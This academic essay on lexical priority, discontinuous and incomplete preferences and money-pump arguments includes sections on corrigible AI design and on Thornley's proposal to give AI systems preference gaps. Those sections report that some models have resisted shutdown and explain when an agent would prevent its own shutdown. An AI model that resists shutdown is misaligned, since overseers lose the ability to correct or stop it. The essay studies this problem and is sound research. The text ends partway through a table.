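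Martin Smith (2024), in *How to model lexical priority*, likewise combines a list of utilities with risks small enough to ignore. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object that a rule for ignoring small risks can lead an agent to ignore even someone's certain death, if the agent divides the time when it could happen into a million moments, each with a tiny probability of death. To avoid this, the rule would have to specify how finely to divide the possibilities.

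### Priority without infinite weight

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer these objections with orthodox expected utility theory. They discuss the view that one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. Lee-Stronach's thesis gives a model in which saving a life is worth 10, and the value of curing headaches rises with their number but never reaches 10. When the results are certain, the agent always saves the life. But if the agent must choose between a charity with a 1 per cent chance of saving a life and one that will certainly cure ten thousand headaches, the expected values are 0.1 and about 5, so the agent cures the headaches.

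This agent satisfies continuity, so it gives up the idea that one goal outranks another at any odds. How much priority remains depends on the ceiling on the total value of cured headaches. If saving a life is worth 10 and the ceiling is also 10, a 99 per cent chance of saving a life is worth 9.9, and some number of cured headaches is worth more. The priority then holds only when saving the life is certain, and Huemer considers such a priority pointless. If the ceiling is 5, even a 50 per cent chance of saving a life outranks any number of headaches. The second version seems closer to what most people who accept the priority have in mind.

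The model has its own problem with combinations. If the agent values each donation separately, three donations that each cure ten thousand headaches are together worth 15, which is more than a life. If it counts every headache it has ever cured, the value of curing one today depends on what it did years ago. Lee-Stronach suggests that the agent judge together only the claims that compete for its help, including claims it will be able to meet later. This is sensible, but the agent must then foresee whom it will be able to help.

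### Slack

Engineers face a similar difficulty in lexicographic reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system on several rewards in order of priority. The system can only estimate how much reward each action will bring, and two estimates are almost never equal. If it compared them exactly, random errors in the estimates of the first reward would decide nearly every choice. A common fix is to treat actions as tied on the first reward if their estimates differ by no more than a set tolerance.

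Suppose a delivery robot has a tolerance of one in a million and three possible routes:

| Route | Risk of injuring someone | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 in a million | $10 |
| medium | 2 in a million | $20 |
| fast | 3 in a million | $30 |

If the robot compares routes in pairs, it prefers medium to slow and fast to medium, because the difference in risk is within the tolerance and the earnings are higher. But it prefers slow to fast, because those risks differ by two in a million, which is more than the tolerance, so its preferences form a cycle. Goswami and colleagues report that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a pairwise rule of this kind in 1969 to describe how people choose.

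The robot can avoid the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the safest route available. It then rules out the fast route and takes the medium one. But if roadworks close the slow route, the medium route becomes the safest, the fast route falls within the tolerance, and the robot switches to the fast route. The robot now chooses a more dangerous route because it lost an option it was not going to take.

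Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes instead that the agent round each option's expected violation of its duties to the nearest multiple of some unit, and break ties by expected value. Rounding cannot produce a cycle, because each option gets a single number whatever the alternatives are. If the robot rounds to the nearest three in a million, the slow route scores 0 and the other two score 3. The robot therefore takes the slow route however much more it could earn on the medium one, although the risks differ by only one in a million. Rounding makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them, and Barrington accepts this as part of what it means to have an absolute constraint.

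The risks that any tolerance allows can also add up over time. A robot that accepts an extra one-in-a-million risk of injuring someone at each of a thousand decisions a day has about a 31 per cent chance of causing such an injury within a year. Barrington considers an agent that splits one certain killing into many acts, each with a small chance of killing, and suggests that the agent round more finely once it has taken some risk. The agent would then have to keep track of its past risks, as the courts did.

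### When a large finite weight is enough

Huemer recommends giving up true priority. Instead, an act that is certain to break a rule has a finite, possibly enormous, weight W against it, and an act that has probability p of breaking the rule has a weight of p × W against it. If the courier gave its own death a weight of $10 billion, it would accept an extra one-in-a-trillion risk of death for one cent.

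A finite weight W on the first goal can sometimes reproduce lexical choice exactly. Let d be the smallest difference that two options can have on the first goal without being tied, and let R be the largest difference they can have on the second. If W × d is greater than R, the option that is better on the first goal always has the higher total. If the first goal is to minimise the number of deaths, the results are certain, and at most $1 billion is at stake, any weight above $1 billion per death is enough. The courier would need a weight of about $10²¹, because the roads differ by only one in a trillion. If probabilities can differ by any amount, however small, or the sums of money have no limit, no finite weight reproduces lexical choice in every case.

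Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights to design an AI assistant that is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi calls the design lexicographic, but the assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In a single round, it can act on its own, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The weights in this example meet Nayebi's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty for irreversible effects is 0.1:

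| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| defer to the human | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching off | 34 |
| keep the off switch working | 0 if its expected availability is unchanged, otherwise as low as −1 | 23 |
| tell the truth | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| avoid irreversible effects | 0 if there are none, otherwise as low as −1 | 21 |
| do the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

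In general, write α₁ to α₅ for the weights, B for the largest possible size of the task score, and c for the size of the smallest penalty. The weights must be positive, decrease down the list and satisfy:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Nayebi proves that the best single-round policy is then always to wait, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and to pursue the task only within those limits. The proof requires any non-zero penalty to have a minimum size. If c were 0.001 instead of 0.1, α₄ would have to exceed 2,000.

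These weights work even against tiny probabilities, unlike the courier's. Suppose the assistant acts without approval once in a trillion rounds. If it waited in that round instead, it would gain more from deferring than it could lose on the other goals. Nothing changes in the other rounds, so the rarity of the violation doesn't matter. The ridge road, by contrast, pays a billion dollars on almost every trip but adds one death per trillion trips. A finite weight cannot guarantee lexical choice if a tiny risk to the first goal brings a nearly certain benefit.

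The guarantee weakens if the assistant has to learn the scores or if it plans imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation is then at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a total error of 0.001 allows violations in up to 1.1 per cent of rounds. Larger gaps between the weights can lower this limit, provided they do not also increase the error.

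With many rounds, the assistant might break a rule now to do better later. Its designers usually multiply each later round's rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every round of delay. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1 in the current round, a loss of 2 points. If doing so raised the score from −1 to 1 in every later round, the assistant would gain up to 2γ/(1−γ) points, which is 18 when γ is 0.9. The possible gain is at least as large as the loss when γ is ½ or more.

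Nayebi's proof for many rounds therefore requires the safety margins to exceed the largest possible change in later rewards, and raising the top weight alone cannot achieve this when γ is ½ or more. Suitable weights can exist only if γ is below 1/9, although Nayebi says they exist for γ up to ⅓ in the most favourable case. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always less than α₄, while later rewards could change by more than 8α₄γ/(1−γ) because four of the weights are at least α₄. For higher values of γ, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards. Shrinking them all by the same factor would not help, because the margins would shrink too.

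Even with true lexical priority, an agent whose first goal is the discounted total of its deference would disobey once to secure more obedience later. To prevent this, the priority has to apply to each round separately, as it does in Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds.

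## Can an agent with discontinuous preferences be exploited?

A courier who puts survival ahead of money at any odds will pay almost anything for a trivial gain in safety. But a lexical agent like this never has to pay for something it could have kept for free, so an exploiter can't profit from it the way the dean profits from the candidate's cyclic preferences. The exploiter can only come close, by selling the agent smaller and smaller gains in safety without lowering the price.

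### Why a lexical agent avoids sure losses

Suppose an agent knows all the choices it might face, and that these choices and their possible outcomes are finite in number. It ranks plans lexically by their lists of expected utilities. If a plan is best at the start, the agent will never prefer to abandon it at any point it has a positive probability of reaching. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the opposite. Plan P is best at the start and reaches some later point with probability r, which is above 0. At that point the agent prefers another way of going on.
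2. Subtract the expected utilities of going on with P from those of the alternative. The first difference that is not zero must be positive, because the agent prefers the alternative.
3. Consider a new plan that copies P but takes the alternative at that point. An expected utility is an average over what might happen, so at the start the new plan's expected utilities differ from P's by r times the differences in step 2.
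4. Multiplying by a positive number changes neither the place of the first non-zero difference nor its sign. So the agent prefers the new plan to P at the start, and P was not best after all.

The agent can therefore carry out its best plan without special resolve. It can also find a best plan by backward induction, because averaging the best continuations gives the best available average.

To suffer a sure loss, the agent would have to follow a plan that gives it a souring of X when another plan would have given it X. Because the agent prefers X to the souring, the losing plan is not best, and the agent does not follow it.

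For example, suppose the courier will face a one-in-a-billion risk of death tomorrow if it rains, and the chance of rain is a half. A guide offers to remove the risk for $1 today, or for $1 tomorrow if it rains. Both plans are equally safe, and waiting costs 50 cents on average, so the courier waits. If it rains, the courier still wants to pay, as planned.

The proof relies on averaging, which reflects the independence axiom, and does not use continuity. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that discontinuous preferences need not lead to a sure loss. Its example is Stochastic Leximin, a rule under which an agent first minimises its chance of the worst outcome, then its chance of the second worst, and so on. With finitely many outcomes, an agent that follows this rule is one kind of lexical agent.

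The limit to finitely many choices applies to other agents as well as lexical ones. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers in which an exploiter adds money each time. Anyone who never stops accepting must give all the money back and pay a fee. Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms has to forgo some sure gain here, though Gustafsson argues that backward induction keeps it from paying the fee.

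### Two pumps that almost work

The Lexi-Optimist Pump is Gustafsson's scheme for an agent that will accept any chance of a certain prize. Suppose a collector's first goal is to own a particular painting and its second is to have money. A dealer who owns the painting sells the collector a ticket for $1:

| Option | Chance of the painting | Money |
|---|---|---|
| keep the dollar | 0 | $0 |
| buy the ticket | 0.000000001 | −$1 |

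The collector buys the ticket. The dealer will almost certainly keep both the dollar and the painting. If the dealer values the painting at $100 million, each ticket costs the dealer 10 cents on average.

The Lexi-Pessimist Pump works on an agent that will not accept any chance of a certain outcome. Suppose the courier has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a snakebite, and someone sells it an antidote that would certainly save it:

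| Option | Chance of survival | Money |
|---|---|---|
| go without | 0.999999999 | $0 |
| buy the antidote | 1 | −$1 |

The courier pays. An expected utility maximiser that wanted $10 for a one-in-a-million risk would pay only about a cent.

In both cases the price can stay the same however small the chance becomes. Gustafsson derives this from the violation of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and also prefers every mixture of A and C to B. It must prefer B to C by some margin, so some fixed sum could be added to C without making C as good as B. The agent then prefers any mixture of A and C to C plus that sum, so it will give up the sum for even a one-in-a-trillion chance of A. The argument for the Lexi-Pessimist Pump is similar.

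To condemn such purchases, Gustafsson needs a stronger principle than the one behind ordinary money pumps. Both principles concern an agent that knows what choices it faces and could keep X for free by refusing an exploiter's offers:

- The Principle of Unexploitability: the agent does not follow a plan that gives it a souring of X instead.
- The Principle of Limit Unexploitability: the agent does not follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to give it a souring of X, if the souring is worse by a fixed amount.

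Gustafsson says the second principle may not be as plausible as the first. He still finds it compelling, because the exploiter collects a fixed payment at almost no risk, but he says the case for continuity falls just short of being a money-pump argument.

This caution is justified because the egg's owner gets nothing for the dollar it pays to keep the egg, whereas the collector gets a chance of the painting, which it values more than any sum of money. A single purchase doesn't show that anything is wrong either, since an agent with continuous preferences would also pay $1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of something worth more than a billion dollars to it. The collector differs only in that it would still pay $1 however small the chance was. The second principle is therefore a criticism of the collector's pattern of choices across possible offers, none of which is a clear case of exploitation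 on its own.

Gustafsson considers the objection that the agent may prefer A to C by an infinite amount. He replies that it should then be willing to pay any finite sum for the tiniest increase in its chance of A, which seems fanatical. But he adds in a note that an infinite difference may be what would justify such behaviour, and that his argument is compelling for agents for whom no infinite differences are rationally permissible. This concession greatly weakens the argument against lexical agents. The collector values any increase in its chance of the painting above every sum of money, and the dispute is about whether that can be rational.

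The pumps can still cost the agent a lot of money. If the collector buys a million tickets, each for a separate draw, it pays $1 million for about one chance in a thousand of owning the painting, and it prefers that chance to keeping the money.

### Ignoring small chances altogether

One might try to protect an agent from such schemes by making it treat very small probabilities as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines this policy, called probability discounting. Its main appeal is that it deals with Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent whose utilities have no upper limit will pay if the promised reward is large enough. An agent that ignores the tiny chance of the reward keeps its money.

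However, probability discounting violates continuity too. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below one in a million, and otherwise maximises expected money. It values a ticket with exactly a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million at $10, so it prefers the ticket to a sure $5, and a sure $5 to nothing. But any chance of getting nothing instead of the ticket lowers its overall chance of winning below one in a million, so it ignores the prize and prefers the $5.

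This makes the agent easy to overcharge. Suppose it has a 99.9999 per cent chance of receiving the ticket. It considers this chance worthless, so it will pay up to $10 to receive the ticket for certain. The payment raises its chance of winning the $10 million by only one in a trillion, which an ordinary maximiser of expected money would value at a thousandth of a cent. Unlike the collector, this agent does not value the prize infinitely, so Gustafsson's concession does not excuse the payment.

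It does not help much if the agent also ignores a probability of exactly one in a million. There is then no smallest probability that it counts, and this example no longer violates continuity. But Kosonen shows that the agent then violates a related axiom, Mixture Continuity. Under this axiom, an agent that weakly prefers a mixture to Y at a series of probabilities approaching p must also weakly prefer the mixture to Y at p, and the same holds when it weakly prefers Y to the mixtures. Our agent prefers a chance of a large enough prize to a sure $5 at every probability above one in a million, but not at one in a million itself. An exploiter can still overcharge it for a chance just above the threshold.

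A discounter is also indifferent between two gambles that differ only in a state it ignores, even if one pays more in that state. If it breaks such ties in favour of the better gamble, its preferences become lexical, because the ignored states matter only when the gambles are otherwise tied. This again violates continuity.

Probability discounting has a worse problem. It violates independence, which exposes the agent to a real money pump. Suppose the agent has a ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of $100 million, which it values at $150. It knows that if the ticket wins, a dealer will offer to swap the $100 million for a coin toss that pays $300 million or nothing. The agent would accept, because it values the toss at $150 million. But before the draw, its chance of winning the $300 million is only 0.75 in a million. It ignores that chance, so the ticket is worthless to it if it expects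 to make the swap.

The dealer now offers to cancel the later offer for $1. The agent pays and ends up with its original ticket and a dollar less. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the swap. Kosonen finds this sure loss more worrying than the violation of continuity, where the agent at least gets a slightly better chance.

An agent that never looks ahead would refuse to pay the dollar, but the reverse scheme exploits it. It starts with a 0.75-in-a-million chance of $300 million, which it considers worthless, and pays $1 to exchange this for a 1.5-in-a-million chance of $100 million. If it wins, it swaps the $100 million for the coin toss for $300 million, so overall it has paid $1 for the same chance of $300 million it started with.

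Kosonen also considers an agent that resolves to refuse the swap and keeps to its plan, but argues that this leads to unacceptable choices in other cases. She concludes that the pump greatly undermines probability discounting. A discounter also needs some way to tell which small probabilities it can safely ignore, and *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical choices or to cyclic preferences.

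### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas give a more general reason why extreme sensitivity to tiny chances is hard to avoid. Their argument uses a long series of gambles that begins with a guaranteed prize. Each step multiplies the prize by ten, or by any larger number, but reduces the chance of winning by 0.1 per cent. After 20,000 steps, the chance of winning is about two in a billion.

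If the agent prefers each gamble to the one before, transitivity requires it to prefer the last gamble to the certain prize, which makes it reckless. To avoid recklessness without giving up transitivity, it must refuse some step, however much larger the next prize is. Beckstead and Thomas call such an agent timid. The discounter is timid at its threshold, where no increase in the prize can make up for even the smallest drop in probability.

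An agent can also be timid because its utilities have an upper limit, so that at some point a larger prize adds almost nothing. This is compatible with all four axioms. But Kosonen shows that if an agent values outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare and then puts a limit on the total, it will sometimes choose prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

Continuity does not protect an agent from fanaticism. An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utilities satisfies continuity for gambles with finitely many outcomes, yet it pays Pascal's mugger. The mugger has to promise this agent more as the chance gets smaller, whereas the dealer can keep selling the collector chances of the same painting.

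Russell argues in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that some plausible general principles count against fanaticism, but restricted versions of the same principles support it, and all the remaining consistent views are very strange. It would be unfair to treat recklessness as a fault of discontinuous preferences in particular.

### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

An agent with unlimited utilities violates continuity once we allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. The expected payment is infinite, because each possible number of tosses adds $1 to it.

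Suppose the agent values every extra dollar equally. It prefers a ticket for the game to any sum of money, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of a ticket to a sure $1 million. It would prefer any chance of a ticket above zero to the $1 million, so its preferences are discontinuous, even though every prize in the game is finite.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that the problem arises because these agents cannot give the game any value that an outcome could have, not because of infinite utilities as such. These agents also violate versions of independence and the Sure-Thing Principle that apply to infinitely many outcomes. The essay *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* reproduces a money pump that Russell and Isaacs use against such agents, and reports their view that arguments for the ordinary axioms carry over to these versions with at most small changes.

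Such a pump might start with an agent that has a ticket for the game. The agent knows that its winnings will be finite, so it knows that it will later accept an offer to trade them plus $100 for a new ticket. A dealer offers to cancel that trade for $50. The agent pays, because it would rather keep its present ticket and lose $50 than end up with a new one and lose $100. But it could have kept its ticket for free by refusing the later trade.

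The proof that lexical agents avoid sure losses fails here because it subtracts one expected utility from another, and we cannot subtract infinity from infinity. The proof still works for choices among gambles with countably infinite outcomes if every utility function on the agent's list has an upper and a lower limit. The collector's first utility function has both limits, since the collector either owns the painting or does not. Its second can have them too, if there is a limit to how much the collector values money. The collector's preferences would then still be discontinuous, but the St Petersburg pump would not work on it.

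### How gaps and discontinuity are connected

The agents discussed so far could rank any two options. Gustafsson's argument for continuity relies on this assumption, because an agent can also violate continuity by being unable to rank B against the mixtures of A and C. *Money-Pump Arguments* excludes that case by appealing to completeness.

An agent might have two utilities and weakly prefer X to Y exactly when X scores at least as high on both. Let A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−1, −1). The agent prefers A to B, because A is better on the first utility and equal on the second, and it prefers B to C. A mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise scores (2p − 1, p − 1). Its second score is negative whenever p is below 1, so the agent never prefers the mixture to B, however small the chance of C. This violates continuity. If p is at most ½, the agent prefers B. If p is between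 ½ and 1, its preferences have a gap, because it prefers neither the mixture nor B.

The owner of the Fabergé egg violates continuity in the same way. On the two functions, the egg scores 10 and 4, the album for $4 scores 2 and 4, and the album for $5 scores 1 and 3. The owner prefers the egg to the album for $4, and the album for $4 to the album for $5. But any mixture of the egg and the album for $5 scores below 4 on the second function, so the owner never prefers it to the album for $4. This problem occurs only when the middle option costs exactly $4. If it costs $4.01, the owner prefers the mixture as long as the chance of the egg is above 99 per cent.

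Two theorems show that this is no accident. They use two conditions that both seem natural:

- The closed condition is Mixture Continuity, under which a weak preference that holds at probabilities approaching p also holds at p.
- The open condition requires a strict preference for X over Y to survive when we mix a small enough chance of any third prospect into either X or Y.

The open condition is slightly stronger than the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which applies only when the third prospect is worse than both X and Y or better than both. The economist David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that if an agent has at least one strict preference, and its preferences are transitive and meet conditions of this kind on a set of options without breaks, then those preferences must be complete. In 2011 Juan Dubra proved a version for choices under risk. If an agent's preferences are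 transitive, satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference, then any two of completeness, the closed condition and the open condition imply the third.

We can prove that the two conditions imply completeness as follows:

1. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y but has a gap between V and W. Mix V and W each with the same large chance of X. By independence, the gap remains. By the open condition, the agent prefers both mixtures to Y if the chance of X is large enough. Call these mixtures V′ and W′.
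2. Now change Y gradually into V′, by mixing in a larger and larger chance of V′. At the start, the agent strictly prefers both V′ and W′ to the changing prospect. At the end it cannot, because the prospect has become V′ itself.
3. Let M be the point where at least one of these strict preferences first fails. By the closed condition, the agent still weakly prefers both V′ and W′ to M. By the open condition, both preferences cannot still be strict at M, or they would continue a little further. So the agent is indifferent between M and one of the two.
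4. If it is indifferent between M and V′, it must weakly prefer W′ to V′, because it weakly prefers W′ to M. If it is indifferent between M and W′, it must weakly prefer V′ to W′. Either way there is no gap, which contradicts step 1.

An agent with gaps that satisfies independence must therefore violate one of the two conditions. The owner of the egg satisfies the closed condition and violates the open one. It could do the reverse by strictly preferring an option only when both utilities are higher. It would then prefer (1, t) to (0, 0) for every t above 0, but would have no preference between (1, 0) and (0, 0). Since (1, 0) is better in one respect and no worse in the other, this seems a worse fault than violating the open condition.

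We should therefore not count incompleteness and discontinuity as two separate faults in such an agent, because the violation of continuity follows from the gaps in its preferences and adds little to the case against them. The violation also doesn't make the agent behave like the courier. Offered a gamble that gives C with a one-in-a-billion chance and A otherwise, the agent with two utilities may choose B instead, giving up almost a whole unit of the first utility to avoid a tiny loss on the second. But it doesn't have to, because it has no preference between the two options. The owner of the egg would not be permitted to pay $1 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it, because a dollar counts for more than that risk under both of the owner's utility functions.

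The courier's preferences are discontinuous even though they are complete, so by Dubra's theorem they must violate both the closed and the open condition. An agent may acquire this kind of discontinuity when it completes its preferences. Suppose the agent with two utilities ranks options by the second and uses the first only to break ties. It can now rank every pair of options, but it prefers B to every mixture of A and C, so the Lexi-Pessimist Pump works on it. If it instead adds the two utilities with equal weight, its preferences are both complete and continuous, and it prefers the mixture to B whenever the chance of A is above two-thirds.

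## Do people and AI systems with such preferences lose by them?

The dean, the dealer and the other exploiters in these arguments are imaginary. Researchers have looked for incomplete and discontinuous preferences in real people, and more recently in AI systems, but most of their experiments show only that a preference exists or how it affects a choice. In only a few experiments could the subjects lose by having such a preference, and the sums at stake were small.

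### Letting people say they don't know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) showed 639 people pairs of simple gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for any other word, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. For each pair, people could rank one gamble higher, rank both the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. Nielsen and Rigotti then used each person's rankings to predict which of two other gambles the person would like better, and paid bonuses based on that prediction. The prediction left out every pair the person could not rank, so people had a reason not to guess.

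About 39 per cent of people reported at least one gap, but gaps occurred in only 2 to 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who reported any gaps averaged 3.3 in 50 comparisons. Gaps were more common when the choices were harder. In a separate test with 200 people, where some payments were unknown and others appeared as awkward sums, 76 per cent reported at least one gap.

A person might be unable to rank two gambles because she is unsure how likely an event is or how much risk she wants to take. Among people who were unsure of the probability, 43 per cent reported a gap in their preferences, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other people the exact probability, 37 per cent still reported one. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from tastes, which fits a model with several utility functions better than one with several probability functions.

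This experiment measured gaps directly, but nobody could lose anything by having one. A newer method finds gaps outside the laboratory, where researchers often know only how many people chose each option. It doesn't show any loss from gaps either. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, so a person may be unable to rank two options. With a suitable extra variable, researchers can use counts of choices to rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The paper applies the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

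### Paying to put off a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) quotes this story and describes several attempts to study such behaviour in the laboratory.

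In one of these, from 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or wait a week and then choose between the two. Committing earned a small bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred a gap in a person's preferences whenever that person gave up the bonus to wait. Someone who waits and then takes the lottery could have had the same lottery with a bonus, so this is close to a real loss. But a person with complete preferences might also give up the bonus if she expected to find out during the week whether she would need the cash.

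Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments with five headsets, which they offered in every combination of two or more. They required some people to choose a headset each time and allowed others to postpone. At the end, they drew one of the combinations at random for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they had finally chosen. Winners paid £1 in the first experiment, or 50p in the second, if they had earlier postponed choosing from that combination, and £4 or £6 if they changed an earlier choice.

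Of the 154 people who were allowed to postpone, 35 per cent did so at least once. In the first experiment they could try out the headsets before their final choice, so they may have been paying for information. In the second they learned nothing new, but about as many postponed. They owed the 50p only if they won and that menu was drawn, so each postponement cost about half a penny on average. Postponing could even save money, because a person with more than a one-in-twelve chance of later paying £6 to change her mind would expect to pay less by waiting. The choice to postpone therefore may or may not have been a loss.

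In the first experiment, 58 people risked a charge by postponing at least once when the menu contained only one headset. This was the clearest waste, and it had nothing to do with gaps in their preferences, because they had no choice to make. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis.

Only 57 per cent of the people who had to choose made choices free of cycles, compared with 71 per cent of those who could postpone. The difference was largest among the third of people who scored as most indecisive on a personality questionnaire, where the figures were 47 and 78 per cent. This suggests that some apparent irrationality comes from forcing people to choose between options they can't rank. The effect may be partly temporary, since the overall difference shrank from 14 to 8 percentage points when Costa-Gomes and colleagues ignored everyone's first five choices. The effect also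 did not appear in a third experiment, which used lotteries instead of headsets.

Cyclic choices could in principle expose these people to a money pump, but nobody tried to exploit them. There was also little to exploit, since removing fewer than one choice per person, on average, made the rest consistent.

### A gap, a tie or a mistake?

Someone who postpones a choice or says she doesn't know may be indifferent. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore asked people to compare each of two gambles with itself, and 93 per cent called it a tie, while fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. People also reported ties mostly between similar gambles, and said they did not know mostly when the gambles were very different. These results are good evidence that they understood the difference between being indifferent and not knowing which gamble they preferred.

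Another of their checks is less helpful, because it shows that the answers are orderly but doesn't separate gaps from ties. If a person has a gap between two gambles, she should not prefer the first to a version of the second that pays more whatever happens. Of the relevant strict preferences, 87 per cent agreed with this prediction. But the same prediction holds for ties, where the figure was 89 per cent.

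Researchers can easily confuse indifference with a gap in preferences when an experiment has no "don't know" option. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose everything on the menu would receive one of the items at random. People chose both items in 16 per cent of the two-item menus, which Gerasimou treats as indifference. But a person with a gap might also choose both, because she prefers neither item to the other.

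Mistakes are a further problem. Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same 639 people choose between the same gambles without the option of reporting a tie or a gap. People reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated, and 95 per cent of people reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people do not know they have. But the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence for this, because someone with a 14 per cent chance of reversing each answer by accident would have a more than 99 per cent chance of reversing at least one in 40.

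The pairs with the most reversals were also the pairs that other people most often said they could not rank, which is stronger evidence. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern if they were equally likely for every pair, but it could still arise if hard comparisons cause both more gaps in preference and more mistakes.

The economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found that people often gave different answers when asked the same question several times, and that many would pay a small amount to have a random device choose for them. An agent whose preferences are merely incomplete has no reason to pay for this.

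In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl offered people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds on the same prizes, and let them leave any choice to a random device. About half did so more than once. Indifference does not explain this well, since someone who is indifferent at one set of odds should prefer the lottery once its odds improve. The pattern conflicts with models that assume both complete preferences and Certainty Independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same sure prize does not change their ranking.

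Cettolin and Riedl then charged for the random device. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that, among people who used it repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Those who were never willing to pay behaved as Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences predicts, while those who always paid seem to have enjoyed randomising. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also rules out mistakes and intransitive indifference as explanations of the pattern. This is among the best evidence that some people have real gaps in their preferences. It does not show that they lost anything because of the gaps, since those who fit the theory refused to pay.

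### Refusing every trade-off

The evidence on discontinuous preferences comes largely from surveys, in which many people say they would not give up certain things, such as a human life or an ancient forest, for any benefit. Psychologists call these protected values. Taken literally, such an answer does not necessarily violate continuity, because a person might refuse any sum to let a forest be destroyed for certain but accept a large sum to let it face a tiny chance of destruction.

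Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firmly people hold these values in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). They found that people who declared a value absolute often accepted a trade-off if the harm was small and unlikely enough. Those who did had a strong opinion about ordinary cases rather than a lexical preference.

Such a test can refute a discontinuous preference more easily than it can confirm one. If a person accepts a one-in-a-million risk to a forest in return for some benefit, she does not give the forest absolute priority over that benefit. If she refuses, she may only give the forest a very large finite weight and might accept a risk of one in a billion, and no survey can ask about every probability. People also find it hard to imagine the difference between such small risks, so a refusal may show only that they ignored the number. And because the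 questions are usually hypothetical, people who refuse don't actually give up the benefit.

### What forced choices reveal about language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted utility functions to the answers. They concluded that the models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. Larger models chose more decisively, had fewer cycles in their preferences, and came closer to ranking uncertain prospects by expected utility.

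This trend is some evidence against the idea that capable AI systems will naturally have many gaps. But the models were forced to choose, and forced choices can hide gaps in people. A model that always picks the egg over the album may prefer it, or may just have a fixed way of answering when it has no preference. If a model picks each half the time, it may be indifferent or have a gap, and adding a dollar to the egg would help show which.

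The results also concern stated preferences over described outcomes. A model might accept a losing series of trades while working as an agent even if its questionnaire answers are consistent, and one with inconsistent answers might notice such a series and refuse it.

### A proposal to give AI systems gaps on purpose

Elliott Thornley, who proposed the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has turned down, wants developers to deliberately leave gaps in AI systems' preferences so that the systems don't resist shutdown. Some advanced models have resisted it in simple tests.

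*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, including that the agent uses backward induction, it chooses whichever action leads to the lottery it prefers. It will therefore prevent shutdown if it expects to achieve more by continuing to run, and cause shutdown if it expects to do better by stopping. Some philosophers reject backward induction as a principle of choice. Thornley's proposal instead gives up completeness, which all the main theorems of this kind assume.

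Under the proposal, an agent should have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, but should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. For example, an agent writing a policy memo might be able to produce one that scores 6 or 7 in a short run, and one that scores 8 or 10 in a long run. It should prefer 7 to 6 and 10 to 8, but have no preference between the short run that scores 7 and the long run that scores 10.

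Outside such simple cases, an agent is rarely certain when shutdown will come. Thornley argues that an agent with these gaps, if it meets some further conditions, will also be neutral, meaning that it never pays to make one shutdown time more likely than another. One of the test questions in the later experiments shows what this requires:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
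|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave shutdown alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| interfere | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

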